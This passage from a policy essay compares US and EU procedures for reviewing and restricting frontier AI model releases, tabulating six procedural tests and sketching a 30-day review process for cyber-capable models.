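De Mooy wants a published trigger, a time limit, written reasons and an appeal to a different authority. If the time runs out, the release should go ahead unless the government invokes a specific law. Conner would add court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to overturn a restriction. The Atlantic Council wants emergency orders to expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. It also wants NIST's centre, which can't restrict models itself, to lead testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends outside assessors from federally funded laboratories,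 because the NSA director both sets the cyber standard and decides which models meet it.

| Test | US framework, on what is public | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published trigger | No. The threshold is classified | Yes. A compute figure, plus listed criteria |
| Deadline | Partly. Access lasts up to 30 days, but no public rule covers what happens next | Partly. Release needs no approval, but later investigations have no fixed limit |
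| Written reasons | No public requirement | Yes. The Commission must explain its decisions |
| Appeal | No. The order creates no enforceable rights | Yes. Developers can be heard and can go to court |
| Independent testing | Partly. The NSA doesn't work for the developer, but it judges by its own standard | Partly. Developers arrange their own tests, and the Commission may appoint experts |
| Expiry date | None announced for restrictions | Partly. A developer can ask for reassessment after six months, but restrictions don't lapse automatically |

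The EU passes three tests and partly meets the other three, while the US partly meets two. The US score could rise if the White House published a framework with better rules. The EU's score is slightly generous, because fair procedure is easier when the government doesn't have to decide anything before release. Under the Act, a developer could release a model as capable as Astra on the day it finished its own tests, and the Commission might start asking questions weeks later.

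Supporters of a looser system can reasonably reply that secrecy and discretion are necessary. A published benchmark would show developers how to train a model to score just under the limit, and could show attackers what the government can't yet detect. Fixed rules also become outdated quickly. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve its hardest cyber range, and two did. If officials learn that a released model can shut down hospitals, they shouldn't have to hold a hearing before they act.

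These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret and to allow emergency orders, but not to hide what kind of ability triggers a review or how long the process takes. De Mooy points out that export rules have long included public numerical limits for encryption and computer hardware, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The agencies did something similar on 2 December, when they disclosed that AI had found weaknesses in some encryption. They did not name the affected systems, but told the public that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", as The Paypers reported.

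The government can also issue emergency orders quickly and still leave a record. The Atlantic Council would require the government to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a model, and to send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. Officials with enough evidence to suspend a product used by millions should be able to summarize that evidence in a page.

A review that met all six tests might work as follows. A developer's own tests show that a new model has passed a published cyber screen, so the developer gives NIST's testers, an outside laboratory and a first group of vetted defenders access on the same day. The testers use secret tasks, with and without the model's safeguards. By day 30 the government must approve the release, attach conditions, limit it to certain users, ask for a short fixed extension or restrict it under a named law. The government gives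 its reasons in writing, and the developer can appeal to officials who took no part in the decision. Any restriction ends after another 30 days unless new evidence supports it.

Automatic release at the deadline is safer for hosted access than for weights, because the government can still restrict a hosted model a week later but cannot undo the release of weights. The law could therefore allow one further 30-day extension for weights, with written reasons, and require the developer to offer vetted hosted access in the meantime. Defenders would lose little, though researchers and companies that need to run the model on their own machines would wait up to 60 days.
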